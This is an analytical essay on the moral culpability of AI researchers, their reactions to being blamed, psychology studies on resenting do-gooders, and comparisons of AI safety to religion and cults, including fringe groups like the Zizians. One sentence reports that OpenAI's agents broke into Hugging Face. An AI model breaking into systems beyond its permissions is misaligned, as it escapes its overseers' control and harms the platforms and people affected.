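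Most machine learning researchers have never worked on a frontier system. A doctoral student who improves the detection of tumours in scans, or proves a theorem about small networks, seems to be doing work that has little to do with anything that could threaten humanity. An accusation against "capabilities researchers" covers both that student and someone who trains the largest models at OpenAI.

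Research on a topic far from dangerous capabilities can still contribute to them, because general methods get reused elsewhere. In 2014 Bengio and two colleagues introduced a technique called attention to improve machine translation, and it later became a central part of the models behind ChatGPT. Nobody could reasonably have expected a translation researcher to foresee that, so if the technique added to the danger, the researchers are not to blame for it.

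Some researchers have considered the argument and think it is wrong. They may believe that current methods will not lead to dangerous systems, or that engineers will solve the problems as they appear. Calling them reckless assumes that they secretly accept a risk estimate they reject. They may still be blameworthy if they ought to have known better, but showing that takes more than pointing to famous people who disagree with them.

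One participant in the debate about Vaughan's posts suggested a reasonable standard. The worse a possible disaster would be, the more readily the people building a machine should investigate it, but they should not need less evidence to believe in it. On this view, a researcher who reads the main arguments, discusses them with informed people and remains unconvinced has met the duty to investigate, while one who refuses to look has not. The duty is also heavier for someone training frontier models than for the student working on scans. Many of the academics in Field's survey did not know one of the main arguments, at least by name. Whether they were negligent depends partly on whether anyone had given them a good reason to investigate.

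Bengio's confession illustrates that honest doubt and self-deception can feel the same to the researcher. But an accuser who knows only that a researcher disagrees and earns a good salary cannot tell which of the two is behind the disagreement.

### The defence of a careful lab

Frontier labs often justify their work by saying that they can make AI safer than their competitors would. In Bengio's view, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI (Fortune, 2026). If the technology is coming anyway, a careful lab may develop better safeguards, influence regulation and keep a reckless rival from leading. Someone who works there might then lower the risk of catastrophe while doing capabilities research, which would make the second premise of the culpability claim false for that person.

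Bengio rejected this reasoning in his October appeal. He pointed out that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, and argued that none of them was ready to build it safely. At most one company's claim to be the only moral one can be true, but each could still be right that dropping out alone would make things worse.

Suppose there are three labs, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if they all slow down and 15% if they all race. If only one slows down, the risk rises to 16%, because the others keep racing with one fewer careful competitor. Each lab can truthfully say that staying in the race lowers the risk by one percentage point. But by all racing, they make the risk ten points higher than if they all slowed down. Parfit makes the same point about sets of acts in his example of the torturers.

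Many lab employees describe their position similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. One signatory, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

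It would be unfair to blame a single employee for failing to make three companies slow down, but an employee can still sign a statement, object to a dangerous training run or ask managers to support a joint agreement. Coxon was optimistic that the American labs could reach such an agreement, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Benton also thought the technical problems were solvable, but warned that companies agreeing to hold back together could currently face antitrust lawsuits. A researcher who accepts the 15% figure and stays because leaving alone would do no good still has to explain what they are doing to help everyone slow down.

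## How researchers respond to being told their work does harm

Few machine learning researchers have had to answer the full claim that they are culpable for the harm their work does. More often, a colleague mentions that AI might kill everyone, and the researcher works out what that implies about their own job. Accounts of how researchers then respond are scarce. Two of the most detailed come from online discussions, one about lunchtime conversations at a large technology company and one in which researchers at frontier labs answered their critics directly.

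### An awkward subject at lunch

In 2022 a former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab described trying to talk to colleagues about large-scale risks early in their career. Although the group was not working on anything close to AGI, raising the subject over lunch was a faux pas, because colleagues found it distracting, rude and low-status.

Raising AI safety with colleagues was distracting because the question was deep enough to easily absorb people who enjoy hard problems, and they were already working on one. It was rude because it implied that work they all cared about was harmful, for reasons far outside what they saw as their responsibility. It was also low-status because colleagues wondered if the speaker was one of "those LessWrong people", whom they associated with hostility to social justice and with caring more about imaginary machines than about people who were already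 suffering.

None of these reactions depends on whether the argument is right. The former researcher concluded that most people in machine learning rely on social feedback to decide which moral issues matter, so better arguments would do little to persuade them. The same engineers would gladly join a protest at work about unequal pay. Researchers did accept moral responsibility for AI when their own community already considered the harm its concern. That month, prominent researchers signed a letter condemning a man for training a language model on a hateful web forum and using it to post more than 30,000 messages there.

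This is one person's account, and the writer partly reconstructed the colleagues' thoughts. If machine learning researchers take their moral concerns from their friends, people in AI safety probably do too. Another participant suspected that effective altruists accepted the arguments for AI risk so widely because the people who joined the discussion were already convinced.

The speaker's manner may also matter. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so someone who seems ashamed of worrying about AI encourages others to treat the worry as shameful. The essay relies on its writer's own conversations, but it suggests another reason a nervous junior researcher might get a cold response.

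Confidence would not remove all of the social pressure. A former OpenAI employee described struggling with it while at the company. The account was a reply to a post in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, where Elmore criticised safety advocates for fearing to lose face with the AI industry. The former employee thought AI companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to say that doing so might well kill everyone.

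### An OpenAI researcher's reply

The MIRI essay also prompted the 2025 discussion in which Geoffrey Miller proposed stigmatising people who work on AGI. Participants began to argue about what makes someone evil, and one brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. Another quoted a description of Eichmann's careerism, hinted that it sounded familiar, and, when challenged, said that it fitted many people at frontier labs.

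Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that he was one of the people the stigma was meant to deter and doubted it would work. The Holocaust had wiped out much of his extended family, and he found the Nazi comparisons abhorrent. He wrote that the discussion "does not motivate me to interact with the people holding such positions". He thought PETA, the animal rights group, used similar tactics to promote veganism, without much success.

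One participant answered that if their own beliefs about AI were even roughly correct, people at the labs were committing the greatest atrocity in history, and that Barak ought to understand how someone could think so. Barak said he took the risk very seriously, which was why he worked on alignment. He would still talk to people who disagreed with him, but not to those who compared him to Nazis.

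Barak objected to the comparison and the tactic, not the claim of danger. But Miller had condemned safety staff at the labs along with everyone else, so Barak could not defend himself by pointing out that he was working on the problem. People who already share a critic's fears have little reason to keep talking if the critic counts their safety work against them. Barak still kept talking for a while, and even rewrote a comment to make it less sarcastic, so his case shows that an insult can make someone less willing to engage without ending the conversation at once.

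A capabilities researcher at Anthropic believed their work reduced existential risk overall, but conceded about a 25% chance that it was a "horrible mistake". They thought capabilities research at other labs was probably quite bad for the world. They also agreed that critics could reasonably accuse many lab employees of something like negligence. They rejected only the word "evil", because most of those employees did not believe their work would have the effects critics feared.

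Miller called this special pleading from an industry insider. The researcher had a financial interest in the answer, so some suspicion was fair. But few people will say in public that there is a one-in-four chance their job is doing immense harm. Other lab employees reading the exchange could have concluded that they had nothing to gain from admitting doubt.

### Sorting the replies

In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza tried to explain how young offenders could break rules that they mostly accepted. They argued that offenders learn justifications that protect them from guilt, and that these often come before the offence and make it easier to commit. They described five:

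- denial of responsibility, where the offender blames bad luck, bad parents or bad company;
- denial of injury, such as calling a stolen car "borrowed";
- denial of the victim, which means claiming that the person hurt deserved it;
- condemnation of the condemners, or accusing the police and teachers of being corrupt or spiteful;
- appeal to higher loyalties, where the offender puts friends or a gang above the law.

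Researchers' replies to the culpability claim match some of these techniques better than others.

| Response | Example | Closest technique |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the risk | "Current methods won't lead to dangerous AI." | Denial of injury |
| Denying one's own part | "They would build it without me." | Denial of responsibility |
| Pointing to benefits | "AI will cure diseases." | Appeal to higher loyalties, loosely |
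| Attacking the accuser | "You only want attention." | Condemnation of the condemners |
| Relabelling the work | "What I do is safety research." | None |
| Changing course | "I'll work on something else." | None |

Attacking the accuser is the response that best matches these accounts. Some researchers call the accuser a cultist, and the colleagues in the lunchtime account suspected the speaker of being too privileged to care about real suffering. An accuser's motives may be a reason to check their claims more carefully, but a vain or hypocritical person can still be right about AI.

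Denial of injury fits these researchers less well. A boy who "borrows" a car knows that its owner can't find it, but an AI catastrophe has not happened. A researcher who doubts that it will is making a forecast, just as the accuser is. Denial of the victim has no real counterpart, because hardly anyone in machine learning argues that humanity would deserve to die.

Pointing to benefits also differs from putting a gang first, because AI might kill the same people it might cure. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought superintelligence was more likely than not to kill everyone. The participant nevertheless admitted that the case for slowing down would be much weaker if only people alive now mattered, since AGI might be their best hope of escaping death from old age. The participant also cared about future generations and so rejected that conclusion. People could therefore agree on the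 danger but disagree about whether the benefits justify it.

A researcher can also agree that AI is dangerous but deny contributing to the danger. In the 2022 discussion, one participant described safety as a race between knowledge, which makes AI easier to control, and hardware, which makes a dangerous system easier to build. On this view, any AI research that does not produce faster chips makes the world safer. The argument has a gap, because better algorithms let people build the same system with less hardware. An accuser has to point out that gap rather than just call the argument a denial of responsibility.

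Sykes and Matza wrote about people who had broken rules they mostly accepted. Someone who applies their list to AI researchers has already assumed the researchers are doing wrong. But a denial of responsibility can be true, as when a driver's brakes fail without warning.

Recruiters wanted researchers to change course, which seems to have been uncommon. Many of the academics who talked to Hobbhahn agreed with him, but few changed what they worked on. Some researchers who did change took a long time, including Yoshua Bengio. A recruiter who heard only his early replies to his colleagues' warnings would have thought the conversation had failed.

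### Calling one's work safety

A researcher who dislikes being told their work does harm, but wants to keep their research topic, can start calling the work safety. The accusation then no longer seems to apply, even though the work hasn't changed. For example, someone who reduces a language model's factual errors may describe the project as "improving performance" to a product team and as "making AI reliable" to a safety funder.

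Sometimes researchers are right to relabel their existing work as safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes among its five problems how systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, which researchers were studying before anyone tried to recruit them. Recruiters also encouraged people to make this connection. Hobbhahn suggested safety topics close to a listener's own research, so a student who then recognised part of a thesis as safety work had understood him correctly.

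Calling a project "safety" is misleading when the name hides the project's main effect. Suppose a team makes a model 10% better at following instructions, and the company uses the improvement to sell the model for more powerful and less supervised work. The model misunderstands its users less often, but it also has more chances to do damage. Whether the project made anyone safer depends on which effect is larger.

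It helps to ask what the researcher would do differently if safety were the real aim. They might publish a method that prevents dangerous behaviour but doesn't improve the product, or advise against releasing a model that fails their tests. A researcher who can't name any such difference has probably changed only how they describe their work. The question matters more now that the safety label attracts grants as well as protecting people from blame.

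People also disagree in good faith about which harms "safety" covers. One participant in the 2022 discussion complained that OpenAI's account of the risks of DALL·E 2, its image generator, focused on stereotypes, such as a tendency to draw flight attendants as women, and that this made the dangers of AI look small. A researcher who studies bias could reply that the product was actually causing these harms. Such a researcher is not disguising capabilities research by calling the work safety, even if someone worried about extinction would have chosen another subject.

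### How AI engineers assign responsibility

Interview studies suggest that people who build AI often divide responsibility even when nobody is accusing them of endangering humanity. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, who kept some responsibility for themselves and assigned the rest to others. They saw themselves as mediators between powerful organisations that set the terms of a project, users who decided what to do with the product, and AI systems that might develop beyond their makers' control.

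The way companies assemble software makes this easier. Modern AI systems combine many ready-made parts, which pass through many hands before they become a product. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which discusses these interviews, people take responsibility only for the parts they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. Someone who writes an object-recognition program may never learn that another company has put it in a weapon.

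An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that developers placed the main responsibility on the user, even if they were responsible in other ways. The developers thought of harm mostly as physical injury and ignored a system's wider effects on society. A developer with that idea of harm might worry a lot about a robot arm that could hit someone but very little about a language model.

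These studies are better evidence about AI workers than experiments on students are, but they concern ordinary product harms rather than extinction, and the interviewers asked about responsibility without accusing anyone. The habit of dividing responsibility may be partly self-serving, but it also reflects how large projects work, since an engineer who controls one component has less power than the executive who decides whether to sell the product.

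### Experiments on resentment of do-gooders

People may disparage a minority who act on moral grounds because they expect that minority to judge them. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation. The best-known experiments on it studied reactions to vegetarians and to people who refused to take part in a racist task, and none of them tested AI researchers.

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 American students who ate meat for three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians. Nearly half (47%) gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". Students who expected vegetarians to feel more morally superior to meat-eaters also chose more negative words (a correlation of −0.52). Expecting judgement may cause dislike, but students who already disliked vegetarians may also have been readier to think them smug.

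To separate the two, Minson and Monin ran a second experiment with 255 meat-eating students. They randomly assigned half to consider how vegetarians would judge their morality before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The other half gave their ratings first. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were worse, students who had thought about being judged gave an average rating of 3.79, compared with 3.62 for the others. Imagining disapproval made the ratings worse by only about a sixth of a point, and both averages were slightly favourable.

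In a follow-up survey of 67 people, including 24 vegetarians, meat-eaters overestimated how immoral vegetarians considered them. On a scale from −3 to +3, the meat-eaters expected an average rating of −1.14, but the vegetarians gave −0.33. Machine learning researchers may similarly overestimate how harshly most safety advocates judge them, though nobody seems to have measured this. But a researcher who had read Miller's posts would have had good reason to expect harsh judgement from at least some advocates.

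In the second experiment, students who thought about vegetarians' disapproval and then had a chance to rate vegetarians badly unexpectedly defended meat-eating slightly less than the other group. The difference was too small to rely on, but Minson and Monin speculated that criticising the messenger might make people feel less need to reject the message. If so, a researcher who mocks a recruiter may still be reconsidering the argument.

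Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, studied people who had just done something that someone else refused to do. In the main task, participants played detective and chose a burglar from three suspects. The experimenters made the only Black suspect look guilty by giving him a criminal record and no alibi (Reinhart, 2017, *Resenting moral rebels*). Participants then read a form supposedly from another participant, who had either made the same choice or refused because the task was offensive.

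The first of the four experiments used a speech against the speaker's own beliefs instead of the detective task. People who had given the speech preferred a person who obeyed to one who refused, while observers preferred the one who refused. The detective task gave weaker results. Among those who had chosen a suspect, the preference for the obedient person was not statistically significant in an experiment with 49 participants, but it was in a later one with 117 men. In the final experiment, participants who first wrote about a value important to them did not reject the rebel. The psychologists concluded that people resent a rebel when the refusal threatens their good opinion of themselves.

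Attempts to repeat the final experiment have not confirmed this. A 2015 replication with 75 people online found no statistically significant effect. People who read about an obedient person gave an average liking score of 0.98, while those who read about a rebel gave 0.27. The difference was in the expected direction but could have been chance. Monin objected that the replicators had replaced an eight-minute essay about a personal value with a short online question. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* describes the replication as too small, but also describes the pattern of results in the original experiments as suspicious, because so many only just reached significance. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second failed replication in 2023.

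These experiments do not establish that people resent colleagues who refuse on principle, though they may well do so. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 is one real case to compare with them. If the theory is right, colleagues who stayed should have resented him more than outsiders did, yet several senior colleagues publicly supported much of what he said. Any who resented him had less reason to post about it, so silence from the others is hard to interpret.

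### Blaming people and absolving them

People who accuse others of doing harm also need to know whether blame makes people less willing to change. The closest test again involves eating meat. In *The cost of attributing moral blame*, Shulman, Shnitzer-Akuka and Reifen-Tagar (2021) gave Israeli meat-eaters different versions of a text containing the same facts about factory farming. One version, headed "Eating meat is a violent act", told readers that they knowingly supported the industry. Another, headed "What does the meat industry have to hide?", blamed companies for concealing the truth.

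In the first experiment, with 301 people, those who read the blaming version supported vegetarian and vegan diets less than those who read the absolving version (an average of 4.16 out of 10 against 5.00). They were also less likely to see veganism as a moral question. They remembered the facts equally well, so they had not stopped reading. A second experiment, with 689 people from a paid survey panel, added a neutral version and found no effect, and readers did not see the blaming version as noticeably more blaming.

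A third experiment, with 316 people, used the same three versions and, like the first, found that blame made people less willing to change their diet. Average willingness was 3.87 after the blaming version, 4.45 after the neutral one and 4.67 after the absolving one. Blamed readers were also less confident that they could change.

Across all three experiments, the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the absolving version would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the blaming version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. The experiments did not include a group that read neither version, so they cannot show that a blaming message is worse than no message.

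Teaching people about a harm can change what they do, at least for a while. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* describes an experiment in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of their campus meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. A machine learning researcher would have to change careers, which is harder than changing what to eat but also harder to reverse.

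Shulman and colleagues' results suggest that a recruiter should explain the danger without blaming researchers for it. Benton did something similar in 2026 by blaming competition between companies for unsafe work. But the flyer that absolved readers worked partly by suggesting that they had not known the facts. A recruiter can honestly say this to a doctoral student who has never heard the argument, but not to a senior lab employee whose chief executive discusses the danger in public.

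### What a defensive reply proves

An angry reply to an accusation of harm is good evidence for the accusation only if researchers whose work is harmful get angry much more often than those whose work is harmless. Accusers sometimes treat anger as a sign that they are right, but researchers whose work is harmless also have a good reason to be angry, because the accusation is false. In a hypothetical case, critics accuse 200 researchers, half of whom do harmful work, and 70 of that half and 60 of the others respond angrily. An angry researcher would then have a 54% chance of doing harmful work, compared with 50% for a researcher picked at random.

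A critic who treats agreement as a confession and denial as a sign of guilt has made the accusation impossible to disprove. The Anthropic researcher's exchange with Miller came close to this, since even a reply that granted much of the criticism was treated as special pleading.

A defensive reply can be correct. A researcher may say "my system only counts crops" because they feel insulted, and the claim may still be true. Some researchers may simply think the argument for catastrophe is bad. In the 2022 discussion, one participant who had read the existing arguments found them unconvincing and asked for a case that started from current computer systems rather than from humans or thought experiments. A recruiter could have answered that request with evidence, whatever the participant's motives were.

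## Comparisons of AI safety to a cult or a religion

People who compare AI safety to a religion or a cult may be making any of three claims. Some mean that its beliefs resemble religious ones, with an apocalypse and a hope of salvation. Others mean that its community resembles a church, with revered texts, regular donations and shared houses. The most serious accusation is that AI safety groups control their members.

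Critics often treat claims about belief, community and control as one, but each needs different evidence. Anyone can compare beliefs by reading what both sides have written. To compare communities, a critic has to know how members live, meet and spend their money. A claim of control requires evidence about what happens to people who disagree, keep outside friends or try to leave. One claim can also be true without the others, since a student who reads *Superintelligence* may expect the end of the world without belonging to any group, and an employer may be controlling without having any view on the subject.

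### Who makes the comparison

Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher, told Transformer that the academics whom recruiters wanted to reach had felt the kind of suspicion people have about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People can turn away a missionary without thinking that the missionary's church mistreats anyone, so her remark is fair evidence that the recruiting made academics uncomfortable, but not evidence of control.

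Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, was more concerned with power. In her 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she argued that effective altruism's influence on AI research had created a race to develop harmful systems. The next year, she said in a report carried by the Anchorage Daily News that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists wanted remedies for existing harms, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said her main interest was the AGI movement's connection to eugenics. These complaints are about an ideology and its influence, and they don't depend on AI safety resembling a religion.

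In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that the AI risk movement "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Millenarians expect a sudden transformation of society, after which a purified world will reward the faithful. Andreessen copied a definition from Wikipedia and inserted AI terms in brackets, so that the group awaiting the transformation became "AI risk doomers". He opposed new restrictions on AI and thought the people demanding them were either naive believers or opportunists who would profit.

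Cade Metz, a technology reporter, wrote "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion" for the New York Times in August 2025, after visiting the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley. He referred to their "near-religious concerns about A.I." and, in an audio commentary, called the prediction that AI would soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith". Zack M. Davis, a writer from the rationalist community, challenged both phrases in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025). Metz replied that he was writing for people outside the technology industry, who needed to know that nobody could say how today's systems would become dangerous enough to destroy humanity.

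Gebru and Andreessen both think concern about extinction has gone too far, but Gebru wants action on the harm that companies already do, while Andreessen wants governments to leave developers alone. Their agreement therefore supports neither programme. Metz presented himself as explaining a movement rather than proposing a policy, and scholars of religion have mostly done the same.

### Apocalypse and salvation

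Academics were comparing ideas about AI to religion before the recruiting campaign began. Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and a belief that people would receive purified bodies to live there. He found all three in popular books about robotics and AI. In an interview with AI and Faith, he called the resemblance to Protestant ideas of history and salvation "a perfect match".

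Geraci was writing mainly about enthusiasts such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would escape death by moving their minds into machines. Some people in AI safety share that hope, but they warn of a possible catastrophe that would kill everyone, including those who predicted it. In most religious accounts, by contrast, the end of the world is certain and the faithful survive it.

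AI safety partly fits an outline of apocalyptic stories on a Social Science Research Council website. In the outline, a prophecy calls listeners to prepare, trials follow that usually leave only the worthy, and humanity's survival is then at stake until a god or some other force intervenes. AI safety has the warning and the threat to survival, and alignment research could be compared to the intervention. It has nothing like the trials, because nobody thinks a misaligned machine would spare the worthy.

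The Wikipedia definition of millenarianism that Andreessen applied to AI safety fits his own essay about as well. He said he was there "to bring the good news", which is what "gospel" means, and called the development of AI a moral obligation to our children. He also said that AI could make everything people care about better.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied Roko's Basilisk, a story that appeared on LessWrong in 2010 about a future superintelligence that tortures simulated copies of people who failed to help create it. The story caused uproar and anxiety on the forum. Readers have often compared it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because the alternative may be hell. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), Singler treated the expectation of such a machine as "implicit religion", meaning something that works like religion outside any church.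 She told The Last Word on Nothing she found it interesting that an "explicitly secular community" was borrowing from religion in this way.

Others have since used the Basilisk story to support wider claims. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) includes it in an argument about who should influence regulation. But the story is a poor guide to what safety recruiters believe, because anyone who took it seriously would have a reason to build the machine as quickly as possible, which is the opposite of what recruiters asked researchers to do.

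In a letter to Metz, Davis (2025) objected to the religious explanation, pointing out that Kurzweil's promises of immortality looked much more like religion than Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays did, yet it was Yudkowsky who inspired a movement. Davis thought technologists had found Yudkowsky credible because he wrote about probability and evidence in a language they already used. This is a good reason to doubt that religious appeal explains everything. But it is only one comparison, and Yudkowsky also offered readers a way of thinking to practise with other people, which Kurzweil did not.

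### Texts, tithes and shared houses

The claim about community is easier to support. Rationalists have founding essays, the Sequences, and a winter solstice ceremony. Many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income to charity, the same share as a tithe. Transformer reports that some researchers in these circles live with, date and socialise online with only one another, and that funders work in the same few buildings as the people they fund.

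Nonreligious groups have these habits too. Academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples face in finding two faculty jobs in one place. A religious member of the rationalist community, replying to the essay *Is Rationalism a Religion?*, called rationalism "a marginal case at best" because people had to argue that it was a religion, whereas nobody writes essays to prove that Islam is one.

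The comparison also need not be an insult. One reader of Davis's interview suggested that rationalists heard "near-religious" as "unsupported by evidence" because many of them look down on religion. Newspaper readers, many of whom are religious, might understand only that the concern was about the end of the world, demanded a lot morally and held a community together, all of which is true of some people in AI safety.

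The comparison to a cult or religion fits a core of committed members, mostly around San Francisco Bay, better than it fits the field as a whole. It is much less true of the people the field tried to recruit. A doctoral student who stopped at Hobbhahn's poster in Tübingen, or joined a reading group at MIT, did not move into a shared house or give away a tenth of a stipend.

### Lifton's criteria for thought reform

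In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton examined how the Chinese Communists pressed people to confess and change their beliefs. He described eight features of such environments and offered them as a standard for judging other environments. The table compares these features with the nearest practices in ordinary campus recruiting.

| Lifton's criterion | Meaning | Nearest practice in AI safety groups |
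|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Controlling what people see, hear and say | Weekend retreats |
| Mystical manipulation | Planning experiences that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose | Asking members to send friends a personal invitation |
| Demand for purity | Dividing the world into good and evil, and using guilt and shame | Calls to stigmatise people who build AGI |
| Cult of confession | Making people expose their private thoughts | Keeping notes on private conversations without permission |
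| Sacred science | Forbidding doubt about basic assumptions | Thanking a critic and moving on |
| Loading the language | Replacing thought with stock phrases | Terms such as "x-risk" and "p(doom)" |
| Doctrine over person | Reshaping people, and their view of their own experience, to fit the doctrine | Career advice with a preferred answer |
| Dispensing of existence | Deciding who has a right to exist | None |

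Seven of Lifton's eight criteria for thought reform have some parallel in AI safety recruiting, but most of the parallels are very weak. Lifton's subjects were not free to leave, whereas more than half of the students who enrolled in the Harvard and MIT reading groups stopped attending before the end of the semester. An organiser who kept notes on a sophomore was being rude, but did not have the power that a Communist official who kept records on a prisoner had over that prisoner.

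The parallel with sacred science deserves more attention, because some discussion leaders did treat their assumptions as settled. But members also criticised the movement in public under their own names. George Rosenfeld attacked its free spending in 2022 and later became a deputy director at its largest funder. There was one clear act of censorship on LessWrong, when Yudkowsky deleted the Basilisk post and banned discussion of it there for several years, but people still discussed it elsewhere.

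Lifton warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading", since many moderate groups show some of these signs. He thought every group had loaded language to some degree. He also thought it mattered whether people could leave and still had other paths open to them. By that standard, the campus groups fell far short of thought reform. But the evidence comes mostly from organisers and from critics who stayed in touch, and nobody seems to have surveyed former members systematically.

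Scholars also disagree about whether thought reform is a useful idea outside a prison. Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, writes that most academics who study new religions have rejected theories of brainwashing, including thought reform. He considers these theories circular because critics conclude that a group brainwashes people on the grounds that nobody would otherwise accept such strange beliefs. He notes that in the eighteenth century, one London hospital admitted 93 patients in a single year with a diagnosis of "Methodism". Introvigne has taken a side in a long dispute, and his opponents call scholars like him cult apologists. But he sensibly proposes judging groups by real crimes, such as violence and sexual abuse, rather than by how odd their beliefs are.

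### The Zizians and other fringe groups

A few small groups with roots in the rationalist community committed or suffered serious abuse. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and interviewed ten people connected with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties encouraged frankness but made detachment harder.

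The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after the blogger Ziz. Brennan links them to six violent deaths. Some members attacked their landlord with a sword. According to Leslie, a gun battle in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and one of the Zizians, and someone shot and killed another member's parents in Pennsylvania. Leslie adds that most rationalists are appalled by the group.

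Brennan also describes Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader has been accused of rape, and Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Some of Leverage's teams held hours-long "debugging" sessions that left people with panic attacks. Researchers there began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many came to believe in the occult. Eventually rival factions fought each other with rituals.

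These groups come much closer to Lifton's criteria than any campus club. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated each other and relied on the organisation for meals, therapy and mail. Its teams kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier teams could not see what was going wrong in the others. When a follower objected to something the leader of Black Lotus had done, the leader consulted several other followers and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

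Control does not explain everything, though. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the beliefs themselves were the main cause. The Zizians had argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened, and they then acted on that belief. The man accused of murdering the main witness against several members seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading the blog. If so, nobody had isolated him or worn him down.

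Someone who expects human extinction from AI within a few years may see little point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, but may lack the skills or the health to work on AI safety. Brennan thinks such people join any project that seems likely to help, and the unlucky ones end up in a dysfunctional group. One interviewee said the danger made every action feel meaningful, which gave people confidence but also made them obsessed with whether they were bad.

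The same belief helped other people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got up because he thought the whole future "depends on me getting out of bed". His housemates helped him learn to program, and he now has an ordinary job and donates to AI safety and global health. Brennan found that groups stayed healthy when they worked on something outside themselves, such as writing code or publishing papers, and went wrong when they spent their days analysing one another's minds.

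By this test, a student group that reads technical papers and runs experiments counts as safe. There is also no evidence that the fringe groups are typical. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Nobody has counted how many rationalist groups turn out well, so nobody can say whether half a dozen bad ones is a lot. Brennan still thought the pattern was real enough to need a remedy.

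### How the label explains away evidence

Once someone has decided that AI safety is a cult, almost anything its members do can seem to confirm it. Sincerity can look like blind faith, urgency like expecting the apocalypse, and patience with doubters like a technique. When a reporter told Gabriel Mukobi, the founder of Stanford's AI alignment group, that some people considered the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern. The Anchorage Daily News added that some EA literature "also embraces nonbelievers", citing a website that told readers they were right to be sceptical, which would have seemed open-minded coming from a physics department.

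Andreessen's essay does not allow for an honest warning about AI. He suggested that people who build AI and also fear it are confessing guilt to claim credit for their importance. He wrote that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and he attributed the rest of the alarm to a cult that had drawn in some real experts and wealthy donors. On this account, even a scientist who came to fear AI after years of study would be a convert to the cult.

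People in the movement can make the same mistake about their critics. Several readers of Davis's interview did not think Metz could be honestly mistaken. One was sure that Metz understood the arguments and cared only about denying rationalists status, and another called him a scoundrel who deserved no more attention. An outsider who already suspected a cult would have taken these comments as strong evidence of one. Another reader thought the explanation about status was too self-centred, since people who hurt you usually do it because you are in their way.

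An honest teacher and a skilled manipulator would both be patient, so patience does not help tell them apart. How a group treats people who leave is a more useful sign, because a controlling group has to make leaving difficult.

### Does the resemblance make the fears false?

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. A preacher and an epidemiologist may both warn a city that a plague is coming, and people can check the epidemiologist's warning by looking at the infections. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares predictions of disaster by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Few scientists would reject the evidence for climate change because Christians also expect the world to end.

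The resemblance can still be a reason to check for bias. The same essay suggests that religious stories may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overestimate the danger of AI compared with climate change. If people are persistently drawn to stories about the end of the world, the popularity of such a story is poor evidence that it is true. This should worry people who believe in AI risk mainly because their clever friends do, but those who have examined the arguments have less reason to worry.

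In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci observes that the apocalypses predicted in prophetic books have not happened. That is a good reason to be cautious about any new prediction of the end, but the record could hardly be different, because nobody would be alive to note that a prediction of human extinction had come true.

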